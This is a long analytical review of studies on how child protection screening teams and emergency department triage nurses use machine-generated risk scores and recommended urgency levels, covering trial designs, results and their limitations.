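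They also estimated how the score changed the gaps, starting from the assumption that any change from a 200% reduction to a 200% increase was equally likely. On that basis, the score is unlikely to have widened the gaps by ethnicity, sex or income. The data are much less informative about race, because only 170 of the children were Black.

The results on investigations are more striking but rest on the same 170 children. Without the score, teams were nearly twice as likely to investigate reports about Black children as those about other children, even after adjusting for the score the model would have given. With the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. Across all scores, the rate for Black children fell by 13 percentage points, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Some subgroups have as few as 23 children.

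In Allegheny County, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps narrowed while both Black and white children gained, judging by the rates of mistaken decisions in each direction. Their sample is far larger, but the evidence comes from a before-and-after comparison, so neither study settles the question.

### How a score could help when teams did not follow it

Teams that saw the scores did not investigate high-scoring children more often. In both groups, the investigation rate was almost the same from the lowest scores to the highest, although higher-scoring children later suffered more harm. This is partly because the law and the new allegation determine the decision in many cases. The agency had also investigated 30% of the children with the highest score within the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

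Grimon and Mills propose that the score worked by freeing the team's attention. Without it, a team has to piece together a family's history from scattered records while working out what the caller has alleged. The score condenses the history into one number, so the team can concentrate on the new allegation and on whether anything has changed since the last one. That should help the team choose families who would benefit more from a visit, and some of those visits prevent harm.

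The evidence on attention comes from the notes that teams typed during their meetings. The researchers used a computer to sort the notes into 131 topics, which predicted whether a team could see a score only slightly better than guessing. They also counted words and found that when teams could see a score, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63%. The share with words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose from 65% to 69%.

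These changes are small, and the second is ambiguous because the list of time words includes terms for the past, such as "history" and "previous", as well as the present. The increase could mean that teams talked more about the family's history. Meetings did not become noticeably shorter, so any saving was in attention rather than time.

The evidence that teams chose better is stronger. Both groups of children faced about the same danger at the start, but among those whose reports the team closed, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower if the team had seen the score. Child protection did not investigate these children, so teams that saw the score most likely closed fewer reports about endangered children. Some of these families received voluntary services, but access to the score did not change how much of this help families received overall.

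If the closed cases were safer, the investigated children must have been in more danger. Investigators did find injuries on 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not. If the visits had no effect, we would expect the investigated children to have more later harm on the index, but they did not. This is the main reason to think that the visits prevented harm.

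Grimon and Mills also drew 1,000 random subsamples and found that harm fell most in those where the choice of cases had improved most. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measured improvement by the later harm of children whose reports the team closed, and those children make up 70% of the sample. Chance differences in harm among them would therefore move both measures together.

Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, meaning those in which the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes or the child had recently been in hospital. A summary of messy records ought to help most in such cases. But Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that seeing any number, whatever its value, simply reminded teams to consider the family's past. A trial that gave some teams a score and others a plain summary of earlier reports could separate these explanations.

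### What the score might have achieved alone

Grimon and Mills conclude that teams and the score together do better than either would alone. The trial could only compare teams that had the score with teams that didn't, because letting the score alone decide would have broken the legal rules on what the agency must investigate.

To fill the gap, the researchers ranked the children whose scores the teams never saw by score and supposed that the agency had investigated the top 30%, the same share that teams actually investigated. They worked out each child's harm under this rule in one of four ways.

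| What the team did | What the score rule would do | Harm under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | Investigate | As recorded |
| Closed the report | Close the report | As recorded |
| Investigated | Close the report | As recorded, on the assumption that the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| Closed the report | Investigate | Recorded harm minus an assumed benefit from a visit |

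Nobody knows how large the benefit in the last row is, so the researchers tried a range of values. If a visit lowers harm by 0.5 standard deviations, a child recorded at 1.2 counts as 0.7. A child with no relevant hospital visits cannot improve. The assumption in the third row favours the score rule because it treats the visits the rule would cancel as having no benefit.

Even with that advantage, the rule led to more harm on average than teams with the score did, as long as the assumed benefit of a visit stayed below one standard deviation. That would be a large benefit, about twice the gap between children in foster care and other children. But the difference was not statistically significant, and at larger assumed benefits the average harm was about the same. The calculation also assumes that every child benefits equally from a visit, although the children the score ranks highest might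 benefit more or less than others. The trial is therefore good evidence that the score helped the teams, but only weak evidence that the teams improved on the score.

Among children who scored 20 and whose reports the team closed, later harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had not seen the score and 0.1 above when it had. Adding a default like Allegheny County's, with an investigation forced for every child with a 20, might have helped teams that worked without the score but would have done much less for teams that already had it. The score rule would also have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did on their own, with no sign of a larger reduction in harm for them.

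### Northampton County: more placements, fewer later reports

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. With access to the tool, they received a risk score alongside the usual records and kept their discretion.

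When decision-makers could see the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes.

The supervisors seem to have acted on the score much more directly than the Colorado teams did. The change was concentrated among the highest-scoring children, which freed attention cannot easily explain. A simpler explanation is that supervisors used the score to decide which cases to take more seriously.

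### A forecast that influences its own outcome

Scores of this kind usually predict foster care placement, which is partly the agency's own decision, so their accuracy is hard to judge once staff have seen them. Suppose 100 children receive the top score and the model predicts that 48 of them will enter foster care. Staff would have placed 40 without the score, but they place 48 after seeing it. The prediction now looks perfect, although nobody has learned whether the extra eight children were in danger. If the agency later retrains the model on these records, those placements will reinforce the original prediction.

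The opposite error is also possible. If a high score prompts staff to offer help early, and that help keeps a family together, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful.

Random assignment can show that the score caused the extra placements in Northampton County, but not that the children needed them. Supervisors may have recognised danger they would otherwise have missed. They may also have become more cautious at every level of danger, as the participants in Green and Chen's loan experiment did, or they may have read a forecast of placement as a recommendation to place the child.

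The fall in later reports favours the first explanation, but foster care alone could lower that number, because any new report about a child who has left home would have to concern the foster home. If the score led to 10 more placements, and each of those children would otherwise have been reported once more, the county would receive 10 fewer reports even if nothing changed for any other child.

Some of that reduction would be a benefit, since removing a child from a violent home makes the child safer from that violence. But a count of reports does not measure the harm of separating a child from its parents or distinguish needed removals from mistaken ones.

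Comparing only the children who stayed at home would not fix this. If the score moves the most endangered children into foster care, those left at home will be a safer group than before, and reports about them will fall even if nobody treated them differently. A better check is whether reports fall by much more than the extra placements could explain, in which case something else must have improved. Services can raise the number of reports, because they bring more professionals into the home who might report a concern.

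The Colorado trial has less of this problem because its main outcome comes from hospitals, which neither the teams nor the model's developers control. Grimon and Mills found about 5% fewer new reports there, a change that chance could easily explain. They doubt that reports measure safety well, since the number depends on who is watching the child. Repeat reports from the police fell by 12.5% and those from schools and other educators rose by 7.6%, though neither change was statistically significant. They detected no effect on removals, but the trial had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change.

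The Colorado trial measured harm better, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The Northampton trial shows more clearly that the score changed decisions, but leaves more doubt about whether children were safer.

### Who ran the studies

Vaithianathan's centre built the tool used in the Colorado trial, carried out the random assignment and supplied the scores. The trial is part of a research programme she leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, the other developer of the Allegheny tool. Neither developer co-wrote the Colorado or Northampton study. Grimon and Mills registered the Colorado trial in advance and obtained the hospital records separately, so they were more independent of the tool than the developers were in the main study of racial gaps in Allegheny County.

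Two encouraging trials do not establish that such scores work in general, and a similar trial in Douglas County, Colorado, produced weaker results. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) still describes the evidence on how these tools affect practice as limited. It studies another large US county, where a technical constraint in the case management software created differences in access to the score.

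### Federal money for more pilots

On 28 May 2026, the US Administration for Children and Families (ACF, 2026) announced $6 million to help state, territorial and tribal child welfare agencies pilot predictive analytics. Agencies had until 13 July to apply, according to the official notice, ACYF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026). The chosen agencies are to design, introduce and test their own approaches and serve as demonstration sites that others could copy, according to ACF's listing for the grants.

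The $6 million went to 10 jurisdictions, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, an average of $600,000 each. Grimon and Mills put the cost of the Colorado tool at about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that, so an average grant would pay for a comparable tool and leave money to evaluate it.

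## Douglas County: what caseworkers do when the score appears

In Douglas County, a wealthy outer suburb of Denver, teams of caseworkers were filmed discussing 207 reports of suspected maltreatment in 41 meetings. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses word-for-word transcripts of those meetings. Grimon and Mills, by contrast, had to infer what teams did with a score from the notes that members typed during meetings.

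The county's tool draws on child protection and public benefit records, and its score has the same scale and predicted outcome as the one Grimon and Mills tested. The developers, Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, first applied the model to old reports to see how staff had been deciding without it. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) reports that the county had investigated 46% of the children who would have scored 1, and only 0.3% of those children entered foster care within two years. The county had closed the reports on more than 40% of the children who would have scored 20, and 27% of those children were reported again and entered foster care.

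### A decision first, then the score

Douglas County's teams meet each weekday morning and must agree on whether to investigate, as in Grimon and Mills's trial. The main difference is that Douglas County's teams open the score only after reaching a first decision.

The left side of the screen shows the score on a dial that runs from 1 to 20. In the middle, a chart shows the share of children with each score whom the model expects to enter foster care. During the study, children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of entering foster care, and children who scored 20 had a 35% chance.

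The county debated when teams should see the score. Showing it at the start of the discussion might save time and make teams less likely to look only for evidence that fits their first impression. But staff worried that a team that saw a high score would send an investigator without thinking further. In a four-week pilot, teams saw the score before the discussion for about two weeks and after a preliminary decision for the rest. The county then chose to show it after the preliminary decision.

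All screening staff had three hours of training. Trainers stressed that the score does not account for the allegations in the new report or require any particular decision. They also ran mock meetings. In similar mock meetings before the launch, staff agreed that scores made them think more critically, and several said they would have thought differently without one.

In the filmed meetings, teams spent from 1 to 40 minutes on each report, and about 12 on average. They spent about 3 minutes on the family's history, 4.5 on the report itself and just under 3 on the first discussion, which left less than 2 minutes for everything else, including the score. Most reports were ambiguous. Callers left out important facts, or divorcing parents accused each other.

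### Accepting, ignoring and explaining away

When a score matched the team's decision, caseworkers noted the match and moved on. One team that had closed a report and then saw a low score said this "makes sense". Eiermann and colleagues never saw a caseworker question a score that agreed with the team. But as in Allegheny County, staff could be counting the same family history twice.

Scores in the middle of the range frustrated teams. One team could not decide whether a complicated report justified an investigation, so they opened the score and found an 8. A member said that this was "probably about how we're feeling", although an 8 meant that the child had less than a 5% chance of entering foster care within two years. Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", although it was above the midpoint for the whole Denver area and Douglas County families tend to score lower than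 that. The chart could have clarified what the scores meant, but caseworkers talked only about the number. The researchers suggest that staff overlooked the percentages or found them too similar in the middle of the range to be useful.

Teams engaged most with scores that differed from their own assessments. Caseworkers often guessed the score before they opened it. One guessed 8 and learned that it was 15. After asking whether the family had much history and hearing that it was "not too bad", the caseworker decided to stick with 8.

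Caseworkers gave several reasons for setting such scores aside:

- **Old history.** A team closed a report despite a 19 because the family's earlier problems, including concerns about the parents' substance use, were "from the past" and the county had already investigated them.
- **Too much weight on one fact.** A report alleged that the parents abused alcohol but added that they had been sober for two weeks. The team thought the score was too high, "probably because of the alcohol".
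- **Missing context.** A team closed a report of neglect that scored 19. One member pointed out that the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school that day.

Some of this reasoning was sound, because caseworkers had information from the new report that the model lacked, such as a fresh injury or a recent relapse. Other explanations were guesses, because nobody in the room knew how much weight the model gave to alcohol. One caseworker expected a high score because of a parent's criminal record, although the model did not use parents' criminal records. A team that wrongly attributes a high score to an old arrest will discount the score because of something that never affected it.

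Caseworkers also applied these objections selectively. The score always leaves out the current allegation, but teams raised the problem only when they disagreed with the score. The transcripts do not cover what happened to the children afterwards, so they cannot show how many of these dismissals were mistakes. The county's old records suggest that some would be, because many children with closed reports and a score of 20 later entered foster care.

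### Two decisions that changed

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. When the score came back as 16, a caseworker urged the others to reconsider because the child had cuts. Scratching might have caused them, but nobody could rule out abuse. In the other, the team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open report. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker no longer felt comfortable with that decision, and the team messaged the colleagues handling the open report to propose a single investigation.

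Both changes led to more scrutiny of the family. In the first case, a team member already had doubts, and the score gave them a reason to speak up. The prospect of review may also have added some pressure. Managers had planned to check reports that a team wanted to close despite a high score, and in one filmed discussion caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision "because of the score".

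Two changes is a small number, but only some of the 207 reports went to teams that could see the score. If half did, the changes would be about 2% of those reports. A randomised trial would need a great many reports to detect an effect that small.

The researchers also tested whether reports with higher scores were investigated more often and found no association (p = 0.72). They take this to confirm that the score seldom made caseworkers reconsider. But the estimate is imprecise, and within their margin of error, a ten-point higher score could go with anything from about 60% lower odds of an investigation to nearly double the odds. A flat relationship doesn't prove that the score had no influence, either. Grimon and Mills found a flat relationship too, both among teams that had the score and among teams that didn't, in a trial in which children's injury admissions fell.

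Caseworkers knew about the camera, and one remarked that the researchers were watching them. This may have made them follow the procedure more carefully than usual. The recordings were also made soon after the tool launched, and the county has since updated it. Teams moved their meetings online during the pandemic.

In the transcripts, caseworkers opened the score when the procedure required it, then mostly kept the decision they had already made. None of them objected to the tool on principle or treated it as a threat to their authority.

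### The trial behind the recordings

The recordings come from a year-long randomised trial that began in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Each morning, an administrator used an online randomiser to choose which teams would see scores. Researchers at Cornell University, who had not helped build the tool, ran the evaluation. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published the results in *Algorithms and Decision-Making* (2025), and all three also worked on the transcript study.

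According to Eiermann and colleagues' summary of the main result, teams that could see the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to close low-risk ones. This fits the two changed decisions in the transcripts and might reflect a fear of missing a child in danger. Grimon and Mills add that the discussions became slightly shorter. Teams opened the score after their first discussion, so it is unlikely to have saved them much work, though a score that matched their view may have ended some discussions sooner.

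The trial could not show whether the scores made children safer. Grimon and Mills attribute this to disruption from COVID-19 and to how the trial assigned scores. It randomised teams rather than families, so a family reported more than once might get a team with the score one time and a team without it the next. If half the teams see scores, a family with three reports has a 7 in 8 chance of getting at least one team that sees them. The trial can still compare decisions on single reports, but families' exposure to scores becomes too mixed to compare clearly what happened to the children later. In Grimon and Mills's own trial, each household kept its original assignment, which avoided the problem.

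### Scores in the morning, none in the afternoon

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States that introduced its tool on 16 December 2021. The case management system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, which created an accidental experiment. Like Douglas County's tool, this one uses 460 inputs and predicts the same outcome. The score appears with a colour, from green to red, and a label, from "very low" to "very high". Each team has an hour to review up to four reports. It can close a report, send it for an informal assessment or order a formal investigation, which can put a parent on a state register that bars people from certain jobs.

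The data cover October 2020 to September 2023 and contain about 130,000 records, one for each child named in each report. The researchers report that access to the score had modest effects. Teams investigated fewer low-risk reports but did not investigate more high-risk ones. Of the low-risk cases they did take up, they sent more to informal assessment.

The estimates below adjust for the supervisor, the date and the details of the report. They use far fewer records than the full dataset contains, partly because the researchers did not know who had led many of the meetings.

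| Risk label | Change in investigations when the score was available (22,792 records) | Change when the team used the score (6,845 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 points | −1.8 points |
| Low | −4.0 | −9.1 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −8.6 |
| High | +4.8 | −4.2 |
| Very high | +1.6 | −1.7 |

Both columns show fewer investigations of low-risk reports, but by different amounts, and the 3.7-point fall in the lowest band could be due to chance. For high-risk reports, the columns show changes in opposite directions. The second column may also be biased because supervisors chose when to consult the score. Little evidence supports a shift towards informal assessment, since informal assessments in the lowest band fell by 4.9 points when the score was available, while formal investigations hardly changed.

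A larger weakness in the study's design is that unreliable timestamps kept the researchers from telling morning meetings from afternoon ones before the launch. Comparing the two sessions both before and after would have removed any lasting difference between them. The researchers adjusted for other factors instead. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same. That gap is larger than any effect in the table, so the result depends heavily on how well the adjustments work.

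In a separate test, the researchers compared reports just on either side of a boundary between two colour labels, where the predicted risk was almost the same. Crossing from orange ("high") to red ("very high") led to more investigations, including more formal ones. Most of the other boundaries made no difference. As in Douglas County, staff seem to have paid most attention to scores at the top of the scale, and here a change of colour was enough to affect whether and how a family was investigated.

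### Why the effect faded

Haim and Vaithianathan write that the effects were concentrated in the first months and then weakened, although they give no estimates for each period. But teams consulted the tool more often as time went on.

Supervisors may have got used to the score and stopped using it to question their own judgement. The model may have become less accurate as reporting patterns changed after the pandemic. Or staff may have learned from the scores and begun to apply the same reasoning without them. Caseworkers and supervisors choose meetings that suit their schedules, so the same person could attend a morning meeting one week and an afternoon meeting the next. If staff learned from the tool, afternoon decisions would improve too, and the gap between the sessions would close even though the tool was still having an effect. The researchers think this unlikely because staff attend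 these meetings only a few times a month, but they cannot rule it out with their data.

An agency needs to do little if its staff have absorbed the tool's lessons, but it may be paying for something useless if they ignore it. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest a firmer rule, under which teams would investigate reports in the top bands unless they gave a reason not to. Allegheny County's high-risk protocol works much like this, and staff there followed the default more often in later years than at the start.

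### Comparing the child protection studies

*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) compared more than a million investigations before and after 121 counties in eight states adopted risk tools. Staff used the tools during investigations rather than to decide which reports to investigate. Confirmed cases of maltreatment fell by about 1% overall but rose among high-risk children, and later confirmations did not become less common. The effects varied from county to county, so different results in different places are not surprising.

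The studies of screening decisions also vary in when staff saw the score and in what the researchers could measure.

| Place | When staff see the score | Effect on decisions | Effect on children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | While weighing the report, with a default at the extremes | Many more investigations in the highest-risk group | Perhaps fewer serious cases missed, though other changes could explain it |
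| Unnamed Colorado county | After hearing the allegation, before deciding | Same number of investigations, better chosen | Less harm in hospital records |
| Northampton County | Alongside the case records | More placements and services for the highest-risk children | Fewer later reports |
| Douglas County | After a first decision | Slightly more investigations of high-risk reports | Trial could not tell |
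| Western county | In morning meetings only | Somewhat fewer investigations of low-risk reports, then fading | No reliable evidence |

The studies' results differ partly because they measured different outcomes. The evidence for this is fairly clear because one trial, in the unnamed Colorado county, measured several outcomes for the same children and found a benefit in hospital records but not in the number of investigations or later reports. Neither the Douglas County transcripts nor the morning and afternoon study includes hospital records, so they could have missed a similar benefit.

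Lack of time is a weaker explanation, because meetings were about equally hurried in all three counties. Discussing a report took 12 minutes on average in Douglas County, a quarter of discussions in the unnamed Colorado county lasted 15 minutes or more, and teams in the western county had about 15 minutes for each report. The counties differed more in how many families they could visit. Before it had a tool, Douglas County investigated 60% to 70% of its reports, compared with about 30% in the unnamed Colorado county during the trial. A county that already visits most families closes fewer reports, so it has fewer chances to find a child in danger among them. But Douglas County had been closing many reports about children with the highest scores, so it had room to improve.

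According to Grimon and Mills, supervisors at the end of their trial correctly recalled that the score summarised only a family's history. Some Douglas County caseworkers admitted that they had not read the training materials and did not know which records the tool used. Better training may explain the difference, but so may more practice, because the supervisors had 17 months of experience and the caseworkers had only just started using a tool.

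Of the possible explanations, the timing of the score has the most support from what people said in the meetings. Teams in the unnamed Colorado county saw the score after hearing the allegation and before deliberating, while teams in Douglas County saw it after reaching a decision, which the transcripts show them defending. If a score helps by sparing the team from piecing together a family's history, it cannot help much once they have done so. But the counties also differed in their families, their staff and the outcomes researchers measured, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of timing. In Douglas County's pilot, the same staff tried both timings, but about two weeks of each was only enough to help the county choose a procedure, not to measure the effect.

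## Emergency departments: a recommended urgency level for the triage nurse

Child protection teams often spend ten minutes or more on a report and decide together. In an emergency department, one triage nurse has three to five minutes to hear the patient's complaint, check vital signs and medical history, and decide how urgent the case is (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*). Some hospitals now use software that recommends an urgency level, which the nurse can override.

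### The five levels

Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. According to *Is ESI Dead?* (2026), a conference session of the American College of Emergency Physicians, it has been the national standard for more than twenty years. The nurse first checks whether the patient needs immediate life-saving treatment or is at high risk. For everyone else, the level depends mainly on how many kinds of resource, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs, the patient is likely to need.

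The table shows what each level usually means for a patient. The last two columns are based on *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which broke down by level about 1.8 million visits to the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York between 2019 and 2024.

| Level | Patient | Usual route | Share of visits | Admitted to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
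| 1 | Needs life-saving treatment now | Care within minutes | 1% | 65% |
| 2 | High risk, should not wait | Care within minutes | 20% | 39% |
| 3 | Likely to need two or more resources | A standard bed, often after a long wait | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | Likely to need one resource | Fast track, a separate area for quick treatment | 21% | 2% |
| 5 | Likely to need none | Fast track | 3% | 0.5% |

Level 3 causes the most trouble because its patients vary so much. Some will go home after a blood test, and others will spend a week on a ward. Level 3 patients are admitted less often than those in levels 1 and 2, but there are so many of them that they made up half of all the patients Mount Sinai admitted.

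Nurses also make mistakes with the scale and sometimes disagree about the same patient, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department*. The largest study of ESI, by Sax and colleagues, covered 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals and found that nurses gave one patient in three the wrong level. Only 66% of patients who needed life-stabilising treatment received a 1 or a 2. These figures appear in ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023), by Jeremiah Hinson and Scott Levin, who helped develop a rival to ESI.

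A triage error rate depends on how researchers define the right urgency level, and they have not agreed on a definition. Some ask experts to grade the records afterwards, while others check whether the patient later died or went to intensive care. In *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues (2026) object that using death and intensive care admission misses patients who should not wait although their lives are not in danger, such as someone in severe pain from a kidney stone.

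### From three risks to one level

The tool that Hinson and Levin helped to develop began at Johns Hopkins University, whose emergency department adopted it in place of ESI in 2017. It uses what the nurse already records at triage: age, sex, how the patient arrived, vital signs, the main complaint and current medical problems. From these it estimates the probability of three outcomes, which Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, define as follows:

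- **Critical care:** the patient dies in hospital or enters intensive care.
- **Emergency surgery:** the patient has an operation within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department's care.
- **Admission:** the patient is admitted to hospital.

The developers fit a separate model for each hospital. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery crosses a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the risk of admission.

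In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman arrives by ambulance, short of breath and with low blood oxygen. The average patient at this hospital has a 3% risk of needing critical care, and the model estimates hers at 14%. A method called Shapley values divides the 11-point difference among the inputs, giving perhaps 6 points to her oxygen level, 3 to her age and 2 to her arrival by ambulance. The software turns the result into a sentence, such as "Low oxygen and age raise this patient's risk." If 14% is above the threshold for level 2, the nurse sees a recommendation of level 2 with that sentence beside it.

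The sentence helps the nurse check the recommendation. If the oxygen reading came from a loose sensor, she can measure it again. But she cannot tell from the sentence whether the model has weighted oxygen correctly, and it cannot include anything the model never received. The plain wording matters too. In *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review of 40 studies of triage tools, Hong, Crowder and colleagues found that clinicians considered technical charts a burden and preferred summaries in ordinary language.

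The nurse makes the final choice of urgency level. *Electronic tool, clinical judgment replace Electronic Severity Index triage system* reports that nurses using an early version of the tool at Johns Hopkins agreed with its recommendation 85% of the time and otherwise entered their own level with a reason. The paper gives the patient's appearance as an example of something the nurse can judge but the tool cannot.

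The tool also changes what the less urgent levels mean. Under ESI, a patient who needs a blood test and a scan belongs in level 3, even if she is almost certain to go home. A tool that sorts by risk of admission could assign her level 4 and send her to the fast track.

### Before and after in three departments

Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, studied three departments in one north-eastern US health system that adopted the tool on different dates between May 2021 and April 2023. They compared the 180 days before each launch with the 180 days after it, 174,648 visits in all. The counts below come from Levin and colleagues, who used the same data for an economic study. The counts for levels 1 and 2 are what remains after subtracting the other levels from the total.

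| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Critical care patients placed in level 1 or 2 | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The critical care result is the most important for safety. Nurses gave a level of 3 or lower to about one in five patients who needed critical care before the launch, and to about one in six afterwards. They seem to have become better at choosing which patients to rate as urgent, since they gave a 1 or 2 to almost exactly the same number of people as before. They did not become better at recognising patients who needed emergency surgery, although the tool estimates that risk too.

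Patients also moved through the departments faster. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of those minutes to the tool after adjusting for other factors. Taylor and colleagues reported that patients reached their first treatment area sooner, and that times changed most for the critically ill and those who needed emergency surgery, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article that quotes the study. The most likely explanation is the fast track, an area that treats people quickly. Patients who would once have waited at level 3 went there, which left more beds for everyone else. The study did not follow patients after they left the department, so it cannot show whether anyone recovered better.

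Seasonal changes in illness weaken the before-and-after comparison, because the two periods at each department cover opposite halves of the year. The first department to launch the tool did so in May 2021, so its earlier period ran through a pandemic winter, when many people with minor problems stayed away from hospitals. If they later came back, the share of low-urgency patients would have risen even without the tool.

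The additional visits cannot explain the whole increase in levels 4 and 5. The departments had 7,840 more visits after the launch but 12,366 more patients in those levels, so even if every additional visit had been for something minor, more than 4,500 of the increase would remain. Either nurses graded similar patients differently or the other patients had also become less ill. The first is much more plausible because the tool grades the lower levels by a different rule.

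Levin and colleagues treat the extra visits as capacity that the tool created, because the departments did not add staff or space. On that basis, they estimate that the hospitals' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most costs are fixed, or by $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. They acknowledge that any remaining confounding would affect these figures too. The share of patients who left before staff had decided whether to admit them hardly changed, from 2.3% to 2.2%, though a shorter wait should normally reduce it.

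Several of the researchers have a stake in the product. Hinson, who co-wrote the 2025 study, is entitled to royalties from the technology, as are Levin and Johns Hopkins, according to a disclosure in ACEP Now. Levin and Steinhart work for Danaher, the parent company of the tool's maker, Beckman Coulter Diagnostics. According to Hinson, public money paid for the early work, and the US National Science Foundation supported turning it into a commercial product. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a companion paper by Hinson, Levin and colleagues on the same departments, states that no research grant paid for it and lists three authors with posts at Beckman Coulter.

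A randomized trial would be more convincing. Kaiser Permanente's *Improving safety and quality of emergency care* describes a plan for one with a similar tool. It would use a stepped-wedge design, in which departments start using the tool at staggered dates and those still waiting serve as a comparison. The tool is meant for 21 departments in northern California, according to *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, a page from AHRQ, the US agency that funds the project. The trial will also measure whether nurses accept the tool.

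In a randomised study, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) assigned 18,000 adults at an Istanbul hospital to an AI-supported system, ESI or the Manchester Triage System, another common scale. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the AI-supported system than with Manchester triage. That is a very large effect for a change in the order of treatment, and it comes from one author at one hospital. The study compares whole systems, so it does not show what happens when the same nurse works with and without a recommendation.

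### Nurses who agreed with the tool

Taylor and colleagues also grouped nurses by how often they accepted the recommended level. Nurses who agreed often generally did better than the tool would have done alone, and nurses who agreed less often did worse than the tool on every measure. This does not show that agreeing more would improve a nurse's decisions, because the nurses chose when to agree. The researchers note that nurses who agreed often may have "possessed greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS", their abbreviation for the tool.

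Differences in skill alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a nurse must decide only whether each of 100 patients is urgent, and the tool is right about 80 of them. One nurse is right about 90 and another about 60. Neither looks at the tool's recommendations, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. The better nurse will match the tool on about 74 patients, 72 where both are right and 2 where both are wrong. The weaker nurse will match it on about 56, 48 where both are right and 8 where both are wrong. The nurse who agrees with the tool more often is more accurate than the tool, and the other is less accurate, even though neither used its advice.

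A nurse who accepted every recommendation would score exactly as well as the tool, so nurses who scored higher must have gained their advantage on the patients for whom they overrode it. This suggests that some nurses complement the tool.

The low-agreement group is harder to judge. On the study's measures, these nurses would have done better by accepting every recommendation. But the study measured the outcomes that the tool predicts, so a nurse who gives a patient with a kidney stone a 2 because of the pain will disagree with the tool and score badly. Some apparent mistakes may have been decisions that most patients would want. A fair test would randomly show or hide the recommendation for each patient and have experts grade the decisions on everything that matters at triage, including pain.

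### An alert only when the levels differ

With KATE, a triage tool from the company Mednition, the nurse first assigns a level as usual, and the software alerts her only if a different level may fit better. UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts introduced KATE in February 2023 and has since extended it to seven emergency departments, according to *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul* in Becker's Hospital Review.

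*Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning* (2020) compared KATE with nurses on past records from two hospitals, each record having an agreed reference level. KATE matched the reference in 75.9% of cases and nurses in 59.8%. The gap was widest at the boundary between levels 2 and 3, where a mistake can leave a high-risk patient in the waiting room. KATE was right 80% of the time there, and nurses were right 41.4% of the time.

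Three clinicians who graded the same records matched the reference level for 75% to 81% of adults, about as often as KATE did, so the software came close to what an expert can do with a written record. Triage nurses had a queue and only a few minutes, but they could see the patient, and a test on records leaves out what they saw but did not write down.

A tool that alerts the nurse only when it disagrees with her lets her form her own view before she sees a proposed level. But the alert arrives after she has committed to a decision, as the score did in Douglas County, and it has to be rare enough to avoid alert fatigue. If the nurses and the software performed as they did in the 2020 study, they would disagree about at least 16 patients in every 100, because KATE was right that much more often than the nurses.

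The absence of an alert can mean that the nurse is right or that the software has made the same mistake. A nurse who takes it as confirmation risks an error of omission. The Johns Hopkins tool at least shows the nurse a level and a reason for every patient, so the nurse can spot a flaw in either.

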